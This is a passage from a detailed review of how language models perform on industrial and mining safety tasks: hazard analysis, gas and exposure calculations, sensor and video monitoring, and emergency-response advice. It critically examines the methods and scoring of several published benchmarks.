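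Models have also had trouble analysing the results of finished studies. *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025) describes an attempt to use a model to find trends in 800 recommendations from process hazard analyses, the family of reviews that includes HAZOP. The model could not categorise them consistently or find patterns that take expert knowledge to see, although it showed some promise with straightforward engineering evaluations. This is a reason for caution about uses like the one at Kuwait Oil Company, where a specialist had three chatbots look for patterns in accident data.

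### Whether the team or the model should go first

The idea of using a chatbot as a partner in hazard analysis goes back to early 2023. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) called it co-hazard analysis. An analyst describes the system, asks the model whether particular events could lead to an accident, and uses the replies as ideas to follow up. Diemert and Weber tried this with the January 2023 release of ChatGPT on three versions of a water heater, asking 78 questions such as whether switching on the heater too early could make the water dangerously hot.

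Sixty-four percent of the replies contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which still had only a handful of parts. These figures are mainly of historical interest because Diemert and Weber judged the replies themselves and the model is long obsolete. They also observed that reading the model's reasons, even wrong ones, made them think harder and sometimes led them to dangers the reply had not mentioned. This observation is probably more relevant today than the figures.

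Other early work also favoured using models to generate ideas. Collier and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 about six consumer products in November 2023, and product-safety professionals found it better at brainstorming possible failures than at giving specific guidance. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton were more positive about people working through an analysis with a chatbot than Kaya and colleagues were about a chatbot doing one alone.

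The main argument against using a language model to list hazards is that a long, plausible list can lead a team to stop looking for hazards early. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports generating about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. At two minutes a row, checking them would take nearly seven hours. After a day of checking, a team may well feel that it has finished the HAZOP, even though it has not yet looked for hazards missing from the list.

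Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, turns this worry into a calculation. Suppose a team alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model alone finds 65%. If the team then reviewed the model's list with an open mind, it would find 85% of the remaining 35%, for a total of about 95%. Siddique assumes instead that the list narrows what reviewers think of, takes up most of their time and makes them doubt findings that the model did not have, while managers cut the schedule. Under those assumptions the reviewers find only about 9% of what the model missed:

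Model first: 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09 ≈ 0.68

Team first: 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.32 ≈ 0.90

In the second line, the team makes its own list before seeing the model's, and the model then supplies about a third of what the team missed. The model improves the result in this order but makes it worse when the team sees the model's list first.

None of these inputs comes from measurements of safety teams, and some look pessimistic. Siddique assumes that reviewers who spend 30% of their time searching find only 30% as many new hazards, although people tend to find the obvious ones early. Without that assumption and the schedule cut, the model-first result rises to 82%, close to the team's own 85%. By Siddique's formula, letting the model go first does no harm once the model alone finds about 84% of the hazards. (The paper gives 74%, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) Still, asking the team to write its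 list first takes little effort, and it protects against missed hazards if Siddique is right.

The closest thing to a real measurement is a randomised experiment in *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design* (Uddin, Albert and Tamanna, 2024). In it, 162 engineering students looked for hazards in construction designs, either with ChatGPT or without it, and those with ChatGPT found about 40% more. This is good evidence that a model helps beginners, who have seen few building sites and have the most to gain from a list. It is weaker evidence that a model helps experienced teams, and a count of hazards found doesn't show whether the missed ones were trivial or deadly.

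No published study appears to have measured what an experienced HAZOP team misses with and without a model. A good study would give comparable teams the same plant, with serious hazards already known from past accidents, and count how many each team overlooked. It should also vary whether the team or the model lists hazards first. Liang and Sin point out that industrial worksheets for comparison are scarce, which makes such a study hard to set up. Schweidtmann writes that controlled comparisons with engineers, including for HAZOP, are in preparation.

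## Spotting hazards in sensor readings and images

Conditions can change within an hour once work starts, so they need to be monitored. Many workplaces already have gas sensors and cameras, and a language model could in principle check their readings and images for dangers that the fixed alarms miss.

The best models of mid-2026 correctly answer nearly 90% of multiple-choice questions about workplace dangers in images. Models do much worse when they watch footage and must decide for themselves whether something is wrong, and two small models flagged most of the safe scenes as dangerous. For gas readings, a few lines of ordinary code can do the most important calculations, and the main study of how language models handle combined readings provides weaker evidence than it appears to.

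### Exposures that add up

An exposure limit normally covers one substance at a time. If two substances harm the body in the same way, breathing both at just under their limits can be worse than breathing one of them at its limit. Safety specialists check for this with the additive exposure index:

E = C1/L1 + C2/L2 + ... + Cn/Ln

Each C is the measured concentration of a substance and each L is its limit. If E is above 1, the combined exposure is too high, even if every substance is below its own limit.

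Suppose a mechanic in a mine's workshop cleans parts with two solvents that both act on the nervous system. The air contains 60 parts per million (ppm) of one, with a limit of 100, and 35 ppm of the other, with a limit of 50. (The figures are invented.) Then E = 60/100 + 35/50 = 1.3, so the combined exposure is 30% over the limit. The noise dose is calculated the same way, with hours in place of concentrations.

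The index, which adds up readings as fractions of their exposure limits, only makes sense for substances that act alike. Carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying enough oxygen, while coal dust scars the lungs over many years, so 60% of one limit and 70% of the other should not be added to make 130%. A model has to account for what each substance does to the body. It will raise false alarms if it adds up every reading and miss real dangers if it never adds them.

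### Gas mixtures that can explode

The effects of flammable gases also add up, and these gases meet the condition for adding more easily because they all burn. Each gas has a lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration in air at which it can explode. The usual values are 5% for methane and 4% for hydrogen, and NIOSH's *Carbon monoxide* gives 12.5% for carbon monoxide.

Suppose a sample of mine air contains 2.5% methane, 1.2% hydrogen and 3% carbon monoxide. Each gas is at or below half its own limit, so someone who checks them one by one would conclude that the air can't explode. The mixing rule, known as Le Chatelier's rule, adds the fractions:

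2.5/5 + 1.2/4 + 3/12.5 = 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.24 = 1.04

The total is above 1, so the mixture can explode if there is enough oxygen. If the rest of the sample is ordinary air, it contains about 19.5% oxygen, which is plenty. After a fire there may be much less, and the mixture may be unable to explode until restored ventilation brings in fresh air.

A total of 1.04 is also very close to the threshold, and would be exactly 1.00 if the true methane concentration were 2.3% instead of 2.5%. The rule is also an approximation, so nobody should treat 0.98 as safe and 1.02 as dangerous.

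This air would already have set off other alarms. Three percent carbon monoxide is 30,000 ppm, 25 times the 1,200 ppm that NIOSH lists as immediately dangerous to life or health. The methane is also well above the 1% alarm in the supervisor's mine. The mixing rule therefore matters most where nobody is breathing the air, such as in a sealed area or a roadway after a fire. A rescue team needs to know whether the gas there could explode, and a chatbot that compares each gas only with its own explosive limit would give the wrong answer.

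Neither sum would have helped the supervisor from the first example. The methane, at 0.8%, was only 0.16 of its explosive limit, and the carbon monoxide added almost nothing. The exposure index doesn't apply, because methane at that level isn't poisonous. The warning sign was the trend. Mining engineers can measure this with Graham's ratio, which compares the carbon monoxide produced with the oxygen used up and tends to rise when coal is heating. A chatbot would need the readings from an hour earlier to calculate the change, so a good first reply would ask for them.

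### What models do with combined readings

Iqbal's benchmark is the main attempt to test whether language models can spot hazards in sensor readings. It has 60 scenarios in three groups of 20. In the first group, one reading is over its limit. In the second, several readings are raised but none is over its limit. In the third, the model has to identify the type of hazard from the pattern of readings. Iqbal gave each scenario to five models, three times as a table and three times as prose, for a total of 1,800 calls. Every prompt included the limits, and the models had to compare each reading with its limit, decide whether anyone should take precautions, and recommend an action.

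When one sensor was over its limit, the models compared the reading with the limit correctly 97.5% to 100% of the time. In a typical combined scenario, the readings were 56 ppm of carbon monoxide, 1,640 ppm of carbon dioxide, 44 micrograms of fine dust per cubic metre and 810 parts per billion of organic vapours, each about 80% of its limit in the prompt. Iqbal reports that the models listed each reading as within its safe range and concluded that the environment was safe.

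That sounds damning, but there are several problems with the test.

Iqbal's carbon monoxide limit is wrong. Iqbal uses 70 ppm and labels it as NIOSH's level for immediate danger to life or health, which is actually 1,200 ppm. For a full shift, NIOSH recommends an average of at most 35 ppm, and OSHA's legal limit is 50 ppm. The Haz-Map database entry *Carbon monoxide* lists a stricter limit of 25 ppm from ACGIH, an association of industrial hygienists. A reading of 56 ppm that lasted all shift would exceed all three limits on its own. The scenario is therefore more dangerous than Iqbal intended, and a well-informed adviser would have objected to the limit in the prompt. The carbon dioxide limit is too low. Iqbal uses 2,000 ppm, a figure for indoor air quality, while CDC's *Carbon dioxide* (1994) gives 5,000 ppm as the workplace limit.

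Iqbal also states that the formula is for substances with similar effects, but then applies it to carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, dust and organic vapours, which mostly harm the body in different ways. This gives the scenario above an alarming-looking index of 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23. A warning is still reasonable here because four pollutants that are all high at once suggest poor ventilation, but that is a judgement about the likely cause, which the index doesn't support.

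The scoring is the biggest problem. In the combined scenarios, the correct answer to the comparison question is that every reading is below its limit. Iqbal writes that the models gave this answer, yet they scored only 0% to 29% on the question. According to the appendix, the scoring program had been matching words that Gemini repeated from the question before answering, and correcting this lowered Gemini's score from 100% to 0%. Iqbal checked 30 of the 600 combined-scenario responses by hand and found that the program had scored every one correctly, which is hard to reconcile with a score of zero for correct answers. Most likely, the program looks for wording about limits being exceeded and gives no credit when no limit is exceeded.

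The question about precautions is little better, because models lost marks for putting the verdict and the reason in separate sentences. Gemini scored 1% on this question in the combined scenarios, but it also scored only 2% when a sensor was plainly over its limit.

That leaves the recommended actions, where the score is the share of required actions that appeared in the answer:

| Model | One reading over its limit | Several raised, none over |
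| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 59% |
| Kimi | 13% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 2% |

Gemini's drop from 77% to 17% is probably the study's best evidence that a model can handle single limits well and still miss a combination. Kimi and Llama rarely recommended the right action in either case, so their low scores show little about combinations in particular. DeepSeek recommended more than half of the required actions, which doesn't fit the claim that all five models gave no warning. Iqbal doesn't separately report how often the models warned about safe conditions, and a model that always recommended ventilation would have done well in the combined scenarios.

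Current models can add four fractions, but it is less clear whether they do so without being asked, or detect when the fractions shouldn't be added. A site doesn't have to rely on models for this, because monitoring software can calculate both sums for every set of readings. Iqbal also suggests a check of this kind.

### A model trained on gas alarms

Developers can also train a model on a mine's own records. *MIRA-ChatGLM* (2024), from Xi'an University of Science and Technology, describes an early example. The researchers further trained GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, on 10,000 alarm records from coal-mine gas sensors. Each record included the cause of the alarm and how staff responded. Given a new alarm, the model suggests a likely cause and a response.

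Most of the records concern disconnected sensors, followed by sensors under calibration. Fewer concern gas that was really over the limit, and few concern oxygen. The model was therefore trained most on equipment faults and least on dangerous air. It could still save a control room some time, since most alarms there seem to be harmless. But a model trained mostly on harmless alarms may too readily dismiss a real one, and an average score over all alarms would not show this.

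While cleaning the data, the researchers removed the time of each alarm as irrelevant to risk. Without times, the model can't learn that three alarms in ten minutes mean something different from three in a month. The training records also all come from alarms that had already sounded, so none resembles the supervisor's case.

The main scores, between 84 and 91 out of 100, measure how many words and phrases the model's answers share with reference answers, so a dangerously wrong answer can score well, as with the HAZOP worksheets. The paper also states that the model identifies risk signals with over 90% accuracy, but a mine operator would need to know how often it misses real gas alarms specifically.

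### Watching an underground roadway

The most complete mining system comes from the University of New South Wales, in *From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning*. It monitors people, machines and the roof, and has no gas sensors. It works in six steps:

1. A laser scanner and a camera supply a coloured 3D scan of the roadway four times a second.
2. A neural network labels each part of the scan as one of nine things, such as a person, a conveyor or a roof support. Where the network is unsure, the software marks an anomaly.
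3. The software turns the labels into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their positions and the distance between any two that are within 8 metres of each other. Comparing scans over ten seconds gives their speeds.
4. Five fixed rules check the result. One sounds an alarm if a person is within 1.5 metres of a running machine, and another if a collision is three seconds away or less.
5. Every ten seconds, a small language model (Qwen2.5-3B) reads a text version of the graph and looks for dangers that the rules don't cover, such as an unexpected obstacle in a machine's path.
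6. If the last ten seconds aren't enough to judge the situation, the system retrieves up to five similar situations from its records and the model looks again.

The researchers also gave scans directly to PointLLM, a language model built for 3D data, and it reported people in scenes that had none. That is a good reason to use the intermediate steps, although PointLLM could take in only 8,192 points from scans that average 2.7 million.

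The test used 115 hazards:

| Part of the system | Hazards left for it | Caught | Total caught so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | 65 | 65 | 65 (57%) |
| Language model | 25 | 22 | 87 (76%) |
| Language model with records | 25 | 20 | 107 (93%) |

The language model caught 42 hazards that no rule covered, so it clearly adds something here. But the percentages depend heavily on which hazards the researchers chose. The 65 hazards that the rules caught are the types the rules were written for: 20 people too close to machines, 20 converging paths, 10 people in blind spots, 10 crowded areas and 5 cases of poor visibility. If the test had included twice as many of these, the rules alone would have caught 72% of the hazards.

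The 22 out of 25 is probably a little too high as well, because the researchers used the same 25 hazards to choose the best of three language models and to report its score. The other two caught 16 and 19.

The crowding rule triggers an alarm when there are more than 0.06 people per square metre within 4 metres of a machine. That circle covers 50.3 square metres, so three people give a density of 0.0597 and it takes a fourth to trigger the alarm. Yet the ten crowding scenarios had only two or three people each, and the paper counts all ten as caught. Perhaps those people also stood close enough to the machine to trigger a different rule.

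The full system missed eight hazards. In three cases, the language model's output was so badly formatted that the software couldn't read it, even after two more attempts. A monitor that fails this way should raise an alert, because otherwise the failure looks the same as finding no hazard. Four other hazards developed gradually or kept recurring, such as a slowly deforming roof. The stored summaries described these in words and didn't keep enough of the measurements to show the trend. In the remaining case, the model detected an obstacle but gave it low priority.

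About 95% of the test material showed normal operation, so the researchers were in a good position to count false alarms. They report no false alarms for the fixed rules but give no figure for the language model, which is the most important gap in the study. A model that makes an assessment every ten seconds makes 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 29 false alarms per shift from a single monitor.

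In one of the real scans, the language model flagged an area where the roof seemed to have too few bolts. The paper presents this as an unexpected success, since nobody had planned it as a test. But it mentions no inspection of that roof, so the warning could just as well have been a false alarm.

The rules assess a scan in less than a thousandth of a second, after about a tenth of a second of processing. The language model takes 6.7 seconds, or about 10 when it uses past records. If a danger appears just after one assessment starts, the next may not begin for ten seconds and then takes another 6.7, so the warning may come nearly 17 seconds late. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second covers 33 metres in that time, so the language model is of little use against collisions, which the researchers sensibly leave to the rules. The delay hardly matters for a slower danger, such as a deteriorating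 roof.

All 115 hazards were artificial. The researchers scripted some in a simulator and created others by inserting scanned people and vehicles into real scans of about a kilometre of roadway in New South Wales. They introduced one hazard at a time. Using artificial hazards was reasonable, since nobody can stage a near miss at a working coal face, but real mines are harder. The labels in step 2 overlapped with the true shapes by 92% in one set of simulated scans and by 79% in the real ones. When the network had trained only on simulated scans, the overlap in real ones was 21%. The real scans all come from one roadway, so operators of another mine should expect to collect and label their own scans before the system works there.

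### Questions about pictures

Larger models have done well on still images. *SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on workplace photos and the figures in US accident reports. Eighty-four of the questions required the model to identify a hazard.

| Model | All 1,000 questions | 84 hazard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 89.3% |
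| GPT-5.5 | 87.9% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.9% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.4% | 48.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol got 75 of the 84 hazard questions right, or 89%. With so few questions, its true rate could easily be anywhere from the low 80s to the mid-90s, so its lead over GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that it is better at spotting hazards. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. A company that reads about the 89% and then installs a small model to save money could get accuracy close to the lowest in the table.

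Some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety. The scoring program marked an answer wrong unless it could find exactly one option there, so models with untidy answers lost marks. Qwen3.5-9B was right 52% of the time when the correct answer was option A but only 32% to 34% of the time otherwise, which suggests that it often picked A by default.

Zhu and colleagues then trained this same small model on 8,783 similar questions with the reasoning written out. Its overall score rose from 37.4% to 89.0%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, though its 82.1% on the hazard questions was still below GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging for mines that need a small model on their own computers. But practice with one style of question can raise a score this much, so the 89.0% probably overstates how well the model would do on a photo from an unfamiliar site.

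The benchmark provides very little evidence about mining. The full collection includes 8,010 questions about 2,000 images of longwall mining, in which a machine cuts coal along a wide face under movable roof supports. But the paper's breakdown of the test by subject includes only 12 mining questions. Kimi K2.6 got 11 of them right, and Zhu and colleagues warn against concluding much from that.

### Noticing a danger that nobody asked about

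An exam might show a photo of a worker standing between a conveyor and a roof support and ask for the main danger to the worker, with four answers to choose from. As in the exams on safety rules, the right answer is among the options, and here the question also indicates that the worker is in danger. The model can't raise a false alarm unless one of the options is that nothing is wrong.

A model monitoring a camera feed has no such questions to guide it. It has to process hours of footage of the same conveyor, usually with nothing wrong, and determine when to raise an alert and what to report. Scores fall when the test questions give even slightly less help. *iSafetyBench* (2025), an earlier test of eight models on 1,100 industrial video clips, also used multiple-choice questions. The models struggled most with hazardous activities and with questions that had more than one correct answer.

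*SteelBench* (Yarrabothula, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in July on 1,345 security-camera clips from a working steel plant. The workers are often distant figures in dust, steam or glare. The best model correctly identified what a worker was doing 42.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people. When models identified the activity correctly, they still misjudged its safety in 37% to 58% of cases. The best model therefore got both answers right about 18% to 27% of the time.

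The type of question may not explain all of the large gap from the 89% on still images, because security footage is also harder to see. Even people got about 15% of the activities wrong.

Yarrabothula and colleagues also found that models scored up to 17 percentage points higher when a language model from the same family had helped to label the clips and people had not checked the labels. This is a reason to be a little careful with *SafeSceneReason* too, because language models wrote many of its questions.

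*PaSBench-Video* (2026) comes closest to the real task. The models it tests watch a video as it unfolds and must warn before an accident happens. They missed many dangers and often warned when there was no danger. They had as much time as they needed, so their errors weren't due to haste. According to the paper, they would also be far too slow and expensive in actual use.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, November 2026) offers the best explanation so far for the false alarms. The study used 355 pairs of images of a worker and an excavator. The images in each pair differed only in whether the worker stood close to the machine or well clear of it. Two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to classify each scene as hazardous or safe.

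Qwen classified 74% of the safe scenes as hazardous, and InternVL classified all of them as hazardous. Yet both models detected where the worker was. They gave the closer worker a higher hazard score in 79% and 73% of the pairs, respectively, and Zhou could recover the worker's position from each model's internal calculations. When Zhou removed the worker from the picture, Qwen's share of hazardous verdicts fell to 11%. The presence of a worker and an excavator together had the largest effect on the hazard score, 2.4 times that of the distance between them in Qwen and 3.2 times in InternVL. A likely reason is that the two often appear together in text and images about accidents.

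If this explanation is right, sharper cameras won't help much, and some good results are less impressive than they look. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test on household videos, InternVL3.5-8B detected hazards better than GPT-5.1. But InternVL3.5-8B also called every one of Zhou's safe scenes hazardous, and a model that nearly always warns will rarely miss a hazard. *HomeSafe-Bench* reports that the top models often warned too early and describes them as impractical for industry for that reason. Larger models may well do better, but a buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate before judging a model by the share of hazards it catches.

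People miss hazards too. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Sahraoui, 2025) cites an estimate from earlier research that up to 57% of hazards on construction sites go unnoticed, so even a mediocre monitor could catch some that a crew overlooks. But the crew may stop listening after a week of false alarms about workers who are standing in a safe place.

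Zhou tried several ways to correct the false alarms. Changing the parts of the model that seemed responsible didn't remove the bias, but basing the verdict on the model's internal estimate of where the worker stood helped. At the same rate of detected hazards, Qwen's false alarms fell from 64% to 42% of safe scenes. In the University of New South Wales system, software uses a 3D scan to measure the distance, and a fixed rule compares it with 1.5 metres. That rule raised no false alarms in the test.

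## Advice during an emergency

Nobody has yet shown that language models give dependable advice in an emergency. The most direct evidence comes from a test on chemical spills, in which an automatic grader compared the advice of six models with the official guidebook. The best model scored 52.7%. All six models are out of date, and problems with the test make the score hard to interpret. No comparable test seems to exist for mine emergencies.

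People also make many mistakes in emergencies, so a model could help without being perfect. But a crew escaping through smoke may have no way to reach a chatbot and little time to read its answer.

### What the advice must contain

Suppose a tank of ammonia is leaking beside a road. A responder needs to know:

- what is happening (the gas is ammonia, which is toxic to breathe)
- who is in danger (people downwind as well as the driver)
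- what to do first (keep everyone away and stay upwind)
- what to do next, and when (put on breathing apparatus before going near the leak)
- distances and quantities (for example, clear the area for 330 feet around the tank)
- what would change the plan (the wind turns, or a fire starts near the tank)

A reply that includes every correct step could still kill the person who follows it if it lists approaching the leak before putting on breathing apparatus.

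The right first action can also depend on who is there. *Self-escape Core Competency Profile* (Ryan, Brnich and Hoebbel, 2023), a NIOSH guide for underground coal mines, gives rules for a fire when no trained firefighters are underground. A miner who finds a small fire alone should try to put it out and then report it. If two or more miners are there, one should report it while the others fight it. If the fire is spreading quickly and already too big to fight, they should report it and leave. A chatbot told only "there's a fire on the belt" can't choose between these actions without asking how big the fire is and how many people are there.

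### Decisions during an escape

In three US mine emergencies in 2006, more than 80% of the miners who died had survived the initial event but died trying to escape. Ryan and colleagues therefore described what every underground coal miner should be able to do in nine areas, including diagnosing the emergency, finding the way out and using a refuge.

A miner first has to recognise the emergency. At the Wilberg mine in Utah, where a fire killed 27 people in 1984, one miner saw light smoke and took it for diesel exhaust. The next step is to put on a self-rescuer, a portable device that supplies oxygen for a limited time. Carbon monoxide can arrive before smoke, so miners should put the device on at the first sign of smoke or when a gas detector shows unsafe air.

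The crew then has to choose an escape route, leave by vehicle if possible, stay together, and pick up fresh self-rescuers from stores along the way before the oxygen in their current ones runs out. If someone can't walk, the others must decide whether to carry that person or leave them in a refuge, a shelter with its own air. Everyone else uses the refuge only if every way out is blocked.

Some correct actions in an emergency feel wrong. A self-rescuer gets hot and becomes harder to breathe through as it works, so it can seem broken. In one set of mine fires that Ryan and colleagues cite, 29 of the miners who escaped (63%) had trouble breathing with their self-rescuers, and 27 of them took the mouthpiece out or breathed around it in smoke. After the 2006 explosion at the Darby mine in Kentucky, three miners died of carbon monoxide poisoning although their self-rescuers had enough oxygen left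 for them to escape.

A miner might well type "my self-rescuer has stopped working" when the device is only hard to breathe through, which is normal. A safe reply therefore starts by telling the miner to keep the mouthpiece in. A chatbot might instead start by troubleshooting a fault, as it might for any other device, and this could be fatal.

In a NIOSH survey, more than half of rank-and-file miners were less than fully confident that they could explain what the mine alarms mean. Between 41% and 50% had some doubt about where the escape routes were, and 20% to 30% about when to put on a self-rescuer. These figures include miners who were nearly sure. Miners could ask a chatbot about these things on an ordinary day, when there is time to check the answers against the mine's own plan.

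### How well people respond

Queensland has held a state-level mine emergency exercise every year since 1998, according to the Queensland Government's *Level 1 mine emergency exercise reports*. The government's *Level 1 emergency exercise* describes the 2023 exercise at the Aquila coal mine, where a simulated fire on a loader sent smoke into every working area further in. A computer model of the ventilation estimated carbon monoxide levels of 1,000 to 2,500 ppm, compared with a long-term exposure limit of 30 ppm. Crews had to put on self-rescuers, travel to a changeover station and swap to compressed-air sets. They drove towards the exit until assessors announced heavy smoke on the road, then walked the rest of the way beside a conveyor.

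Much of the exercise went well. Supervisors and miners with rescue training took charge, and the simulated casualties got suitable first aid. But about 40 people arrived at one changeover station together, and the air system there was so loud that supervisors struggled to hear the control room on the phone. One miner picked up an empty air set. The firefighting team reached the fire two hours after the exercise began, having stopped to carry out the injured loader driver.

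The most instructive mistake was a wrong count of missing people. One crew left without taking its eight name tags off a board, so a second crew reported eight people unaccounted for. The control room told the second crew to wait, in air that was supposed to be full of smoke, in case it had to go back and search. The control room operator had no quick way of knowing whether that crew was trained to search. The first crew was actually ahead of them, on the way to the surface. A language model working from the same tag board would have started from the same wrong count.

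Assessors had told the crews that the exercise would take place during that shift, so they would probably do worse in a real fire. Some of the faults have also persisted for years. In Safe to Work's *Qld coal mine trial encourages safer practices*, an interview about the 2020 exercise, Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines said that trouble changing from belt-worn to stored self-rescuers was a common finding from past years.

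Inspections elsewhere have found gaps in planning too. NSW Resources' *Coal* covers checks of emergency response at 16 underground coal mines in New South Wales between November 2023 and December 2024. Inspectors recorded 43 findings with issues and served 30 notices, some of which may have concerned other subjects. None of the notices prohibited work.

*Despite Past Success, MSHA's Mine Emergency Response Preparedness Hampered by Persistent Issues* (2026), an audit by the US Department of Labor's inspector general, reports generally good feedback on the federal mine regulator's past responses. It also found that seven of ten states would have to borrow the regulator's radios in an emergency because their own were incompatible, and that the regulator's staff had wrongly issued ten withdrawal orders by phone, without an inspector at the mine. A review of the 2007 Crandall Canyon disaster had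 already warned that such orders, given by someone who has not seen the conditions, could force a mine to stop a rescue or let a fire grow. A chatbot that advises a crew to withdraw or stay is in much the same position as staff who issue orders by phone.

### A test on chemical spills

The Emergency Response Guidebook for US responders is about 400 pages long. According to CHEMTREC, a hotline for chemical emergencies, the responder looks up the chemical by name or by the four-digit UN number on the vehicle's placard to find the number of a guide, which covers fire, health, spills and evacuation. For certain chemicals, a separate table gives an initial isolation distance and a protective action distance. *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances* defines the initial isolation distance as the radius around the spill that only people directly involved in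 the response should enter. The protective action distance is how far downwind people need to evacuate or shelter indoors.

*ChEmREF*, which researchers at the University of Southern California published in November 2025, used this guidebook as its main answer key. It draws on 1,035 hazardous chemicals, although the first two of its three tasks used random samples of 100. These are the scores in percent:

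| Model | Identifying chemicals from everyday names and numbers | Response advice | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 52.7 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 67.3 | 50.7 | 60.0 |
| Med42 (70B) | 61.9 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 60.0 | 42.7 | 49.0 |
| ChemLLM (7B) | 56.8 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 48.7 | 25.2 | 60.0 |

ChemLLM's developers had trained it specially on chemistry, and Med42's on medicine. Neither beat GPT-4o on any of the three tasks.

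**Identifying the chemical.** The models had to convert between a chemical's common name and its UN number, formula, formal name or other names. They were better at finding the common name from another identifier than at doing the reverse, which is encouraging because a responder usually starts with a placard or label. Only exact matches counted, so a model that gave a different but valid name may have scored zero.

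Phi-4 scored 97.2% when converting between formal notations, such as a formula and a string describing the molecule's structure. But some of those questions have no single right answer. The paper's example is converting C₂H₆O to "ethanol", although dimethyl ether has the same formula. Ethanol is a flammable liquid and dimethyl ether is a flammable gas, so they spread differently when they leak. If a responder knows only the formula, the adviser needs to ask for the placard number.

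The models answered questions about 100 chemicals on six topics: fire or explosion, health, public safety, protective clothing, spills and first aid. The questions identified each chemical in four formal notations, for a total of 2,400 questions. A language model graded each answer as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). GPT-4o scored 52.7%, which could mean that nearly every answer was partly correct, or that about half were correct and the rest incorrect. The researchers suggest that incomplete answers are typical, such as one that recommends protective equipment but omits gloves or eye protection.

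The models had to answer without the guidebook, which a responder would have at hand. Retrieval would probably raise the scores a lot, as it did for questions about construction rules. The questions also used formal names and notations that few firefighters would type, so the models might have scored higher with common names.

The exam's 865 multiple-choice questions came from 46 quizzes on a public website. Averaged over the models, scores ranged from 46.5% on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety to 75.6% on hazard communication and workplace safety. One sample question is about how often a truck driver must check the tyres. The exam score is therefore only loosely related to how well a model would advise people during a spill.

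The researchers also had a person check the grading of the response advice. An emergency medical technician with hazardous-materials training, apparently one of the paper's authors, graded 96 answers. The percentages suggest that this means 96 from each of three models:

| Model | Automatic grade, full test | Automatic grade, checked answers | Technician's grade, checked answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
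| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 69.3 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7 | 69.8 | 62.0 |
| Phi-4 | 25.2 | 86.5 | 84.4 |

The technician and the automatic grader gave similar average scores, but they disagreed on 24% of GPT-4o's individual answers. Their averages for GPT-4o were close partly because disagreements in opposite directions cancelled out. The paper names the grader as GPT-4 Turbo in one place and GPT-4o in another, so GPT-4o may also have graded its own answers.

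Phi-4's scores are a much bigger problem, because it did worst in the full test and best in the checked answers. The 61-point gap is far too large to be chance. Either the checked answers were unrepresentative or one of the two results is a mistake, and the paper doesn't explain which. The other two models also scored 17 to 19 points higher in the checked answers, so the 52.7% is an unreliable estimate even for GPT-4o in 2025.

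Published results for newer models on these tasks are hard to find. Current models would very likely do better on the exam questions, given their scores on other safety exams, but it is unclear how much their advice on emergency response has improved.

### Scoring a distance

The most worrying error in *ChEmREF* is that models leave out numbers. When the guidebook's advice included a distance, time or other quantity, the models gave one of the right type in only 20% of cases. A responder told only to "evacuate the area" still has to decide where to put the barrier.

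For answers that did include a number, the researchers calculated the mean absolute relative error, where y is the guidebook's value, ŷ is the model's and n is the number of answers:

error = (1/n) × Σ |y − ŷ| / y

They use it as a measure of how cautious the models are. Here is what it gives for single answers when the guidebook's distance is 330 feet:

| Model's advice | Error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 feet | 1.0 |
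| 165 feet | 0.5 |
| 330 feet | 0 |
| 660 feet | 1.0 |
| 990 feet | 2.0 |

A recommended distance that is too short can never score worse than 1, while there is no limit on how badly one that is too long can score. Telling people that they can stand next to the leak therefore scores better than telling them to stay three times as far away as necessary.

GPT-4o had the lowest average error, 2.0. That average could come from 100 answers that each triple the correct distance, or from 90 answers of zero feet and 10 that are 12 times the correct distance, since (90 × 1 + 10 × 11) / 100 = 2.0. The researchers report that the errors they looked at included overestimates, and ChemLLM's average of 120 must come mostly from huge ones. But a fire chief would most want to know how often a model gave a distance that was too short, and the researchers don't report this.

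A better measure would report separately:

- how often the model gave no number when one was necessary
- how often its number was on the dangerous side, and how far off the worst ones were
- how often it was excessively cautious, for example by more than a factor of two

Overly cautious advice can take people and time away from the leak, since tripling the evacuation radius means clearing nine times the area. But this error shouldn't be judged as worse than advice that sends people into the gas. Whether a number is dangerous when it is too high or too low depends on what it is for. A waiting time before re-entry is dangerous if it is too short, while a time limit for working in the area is dangerous if it is too long.

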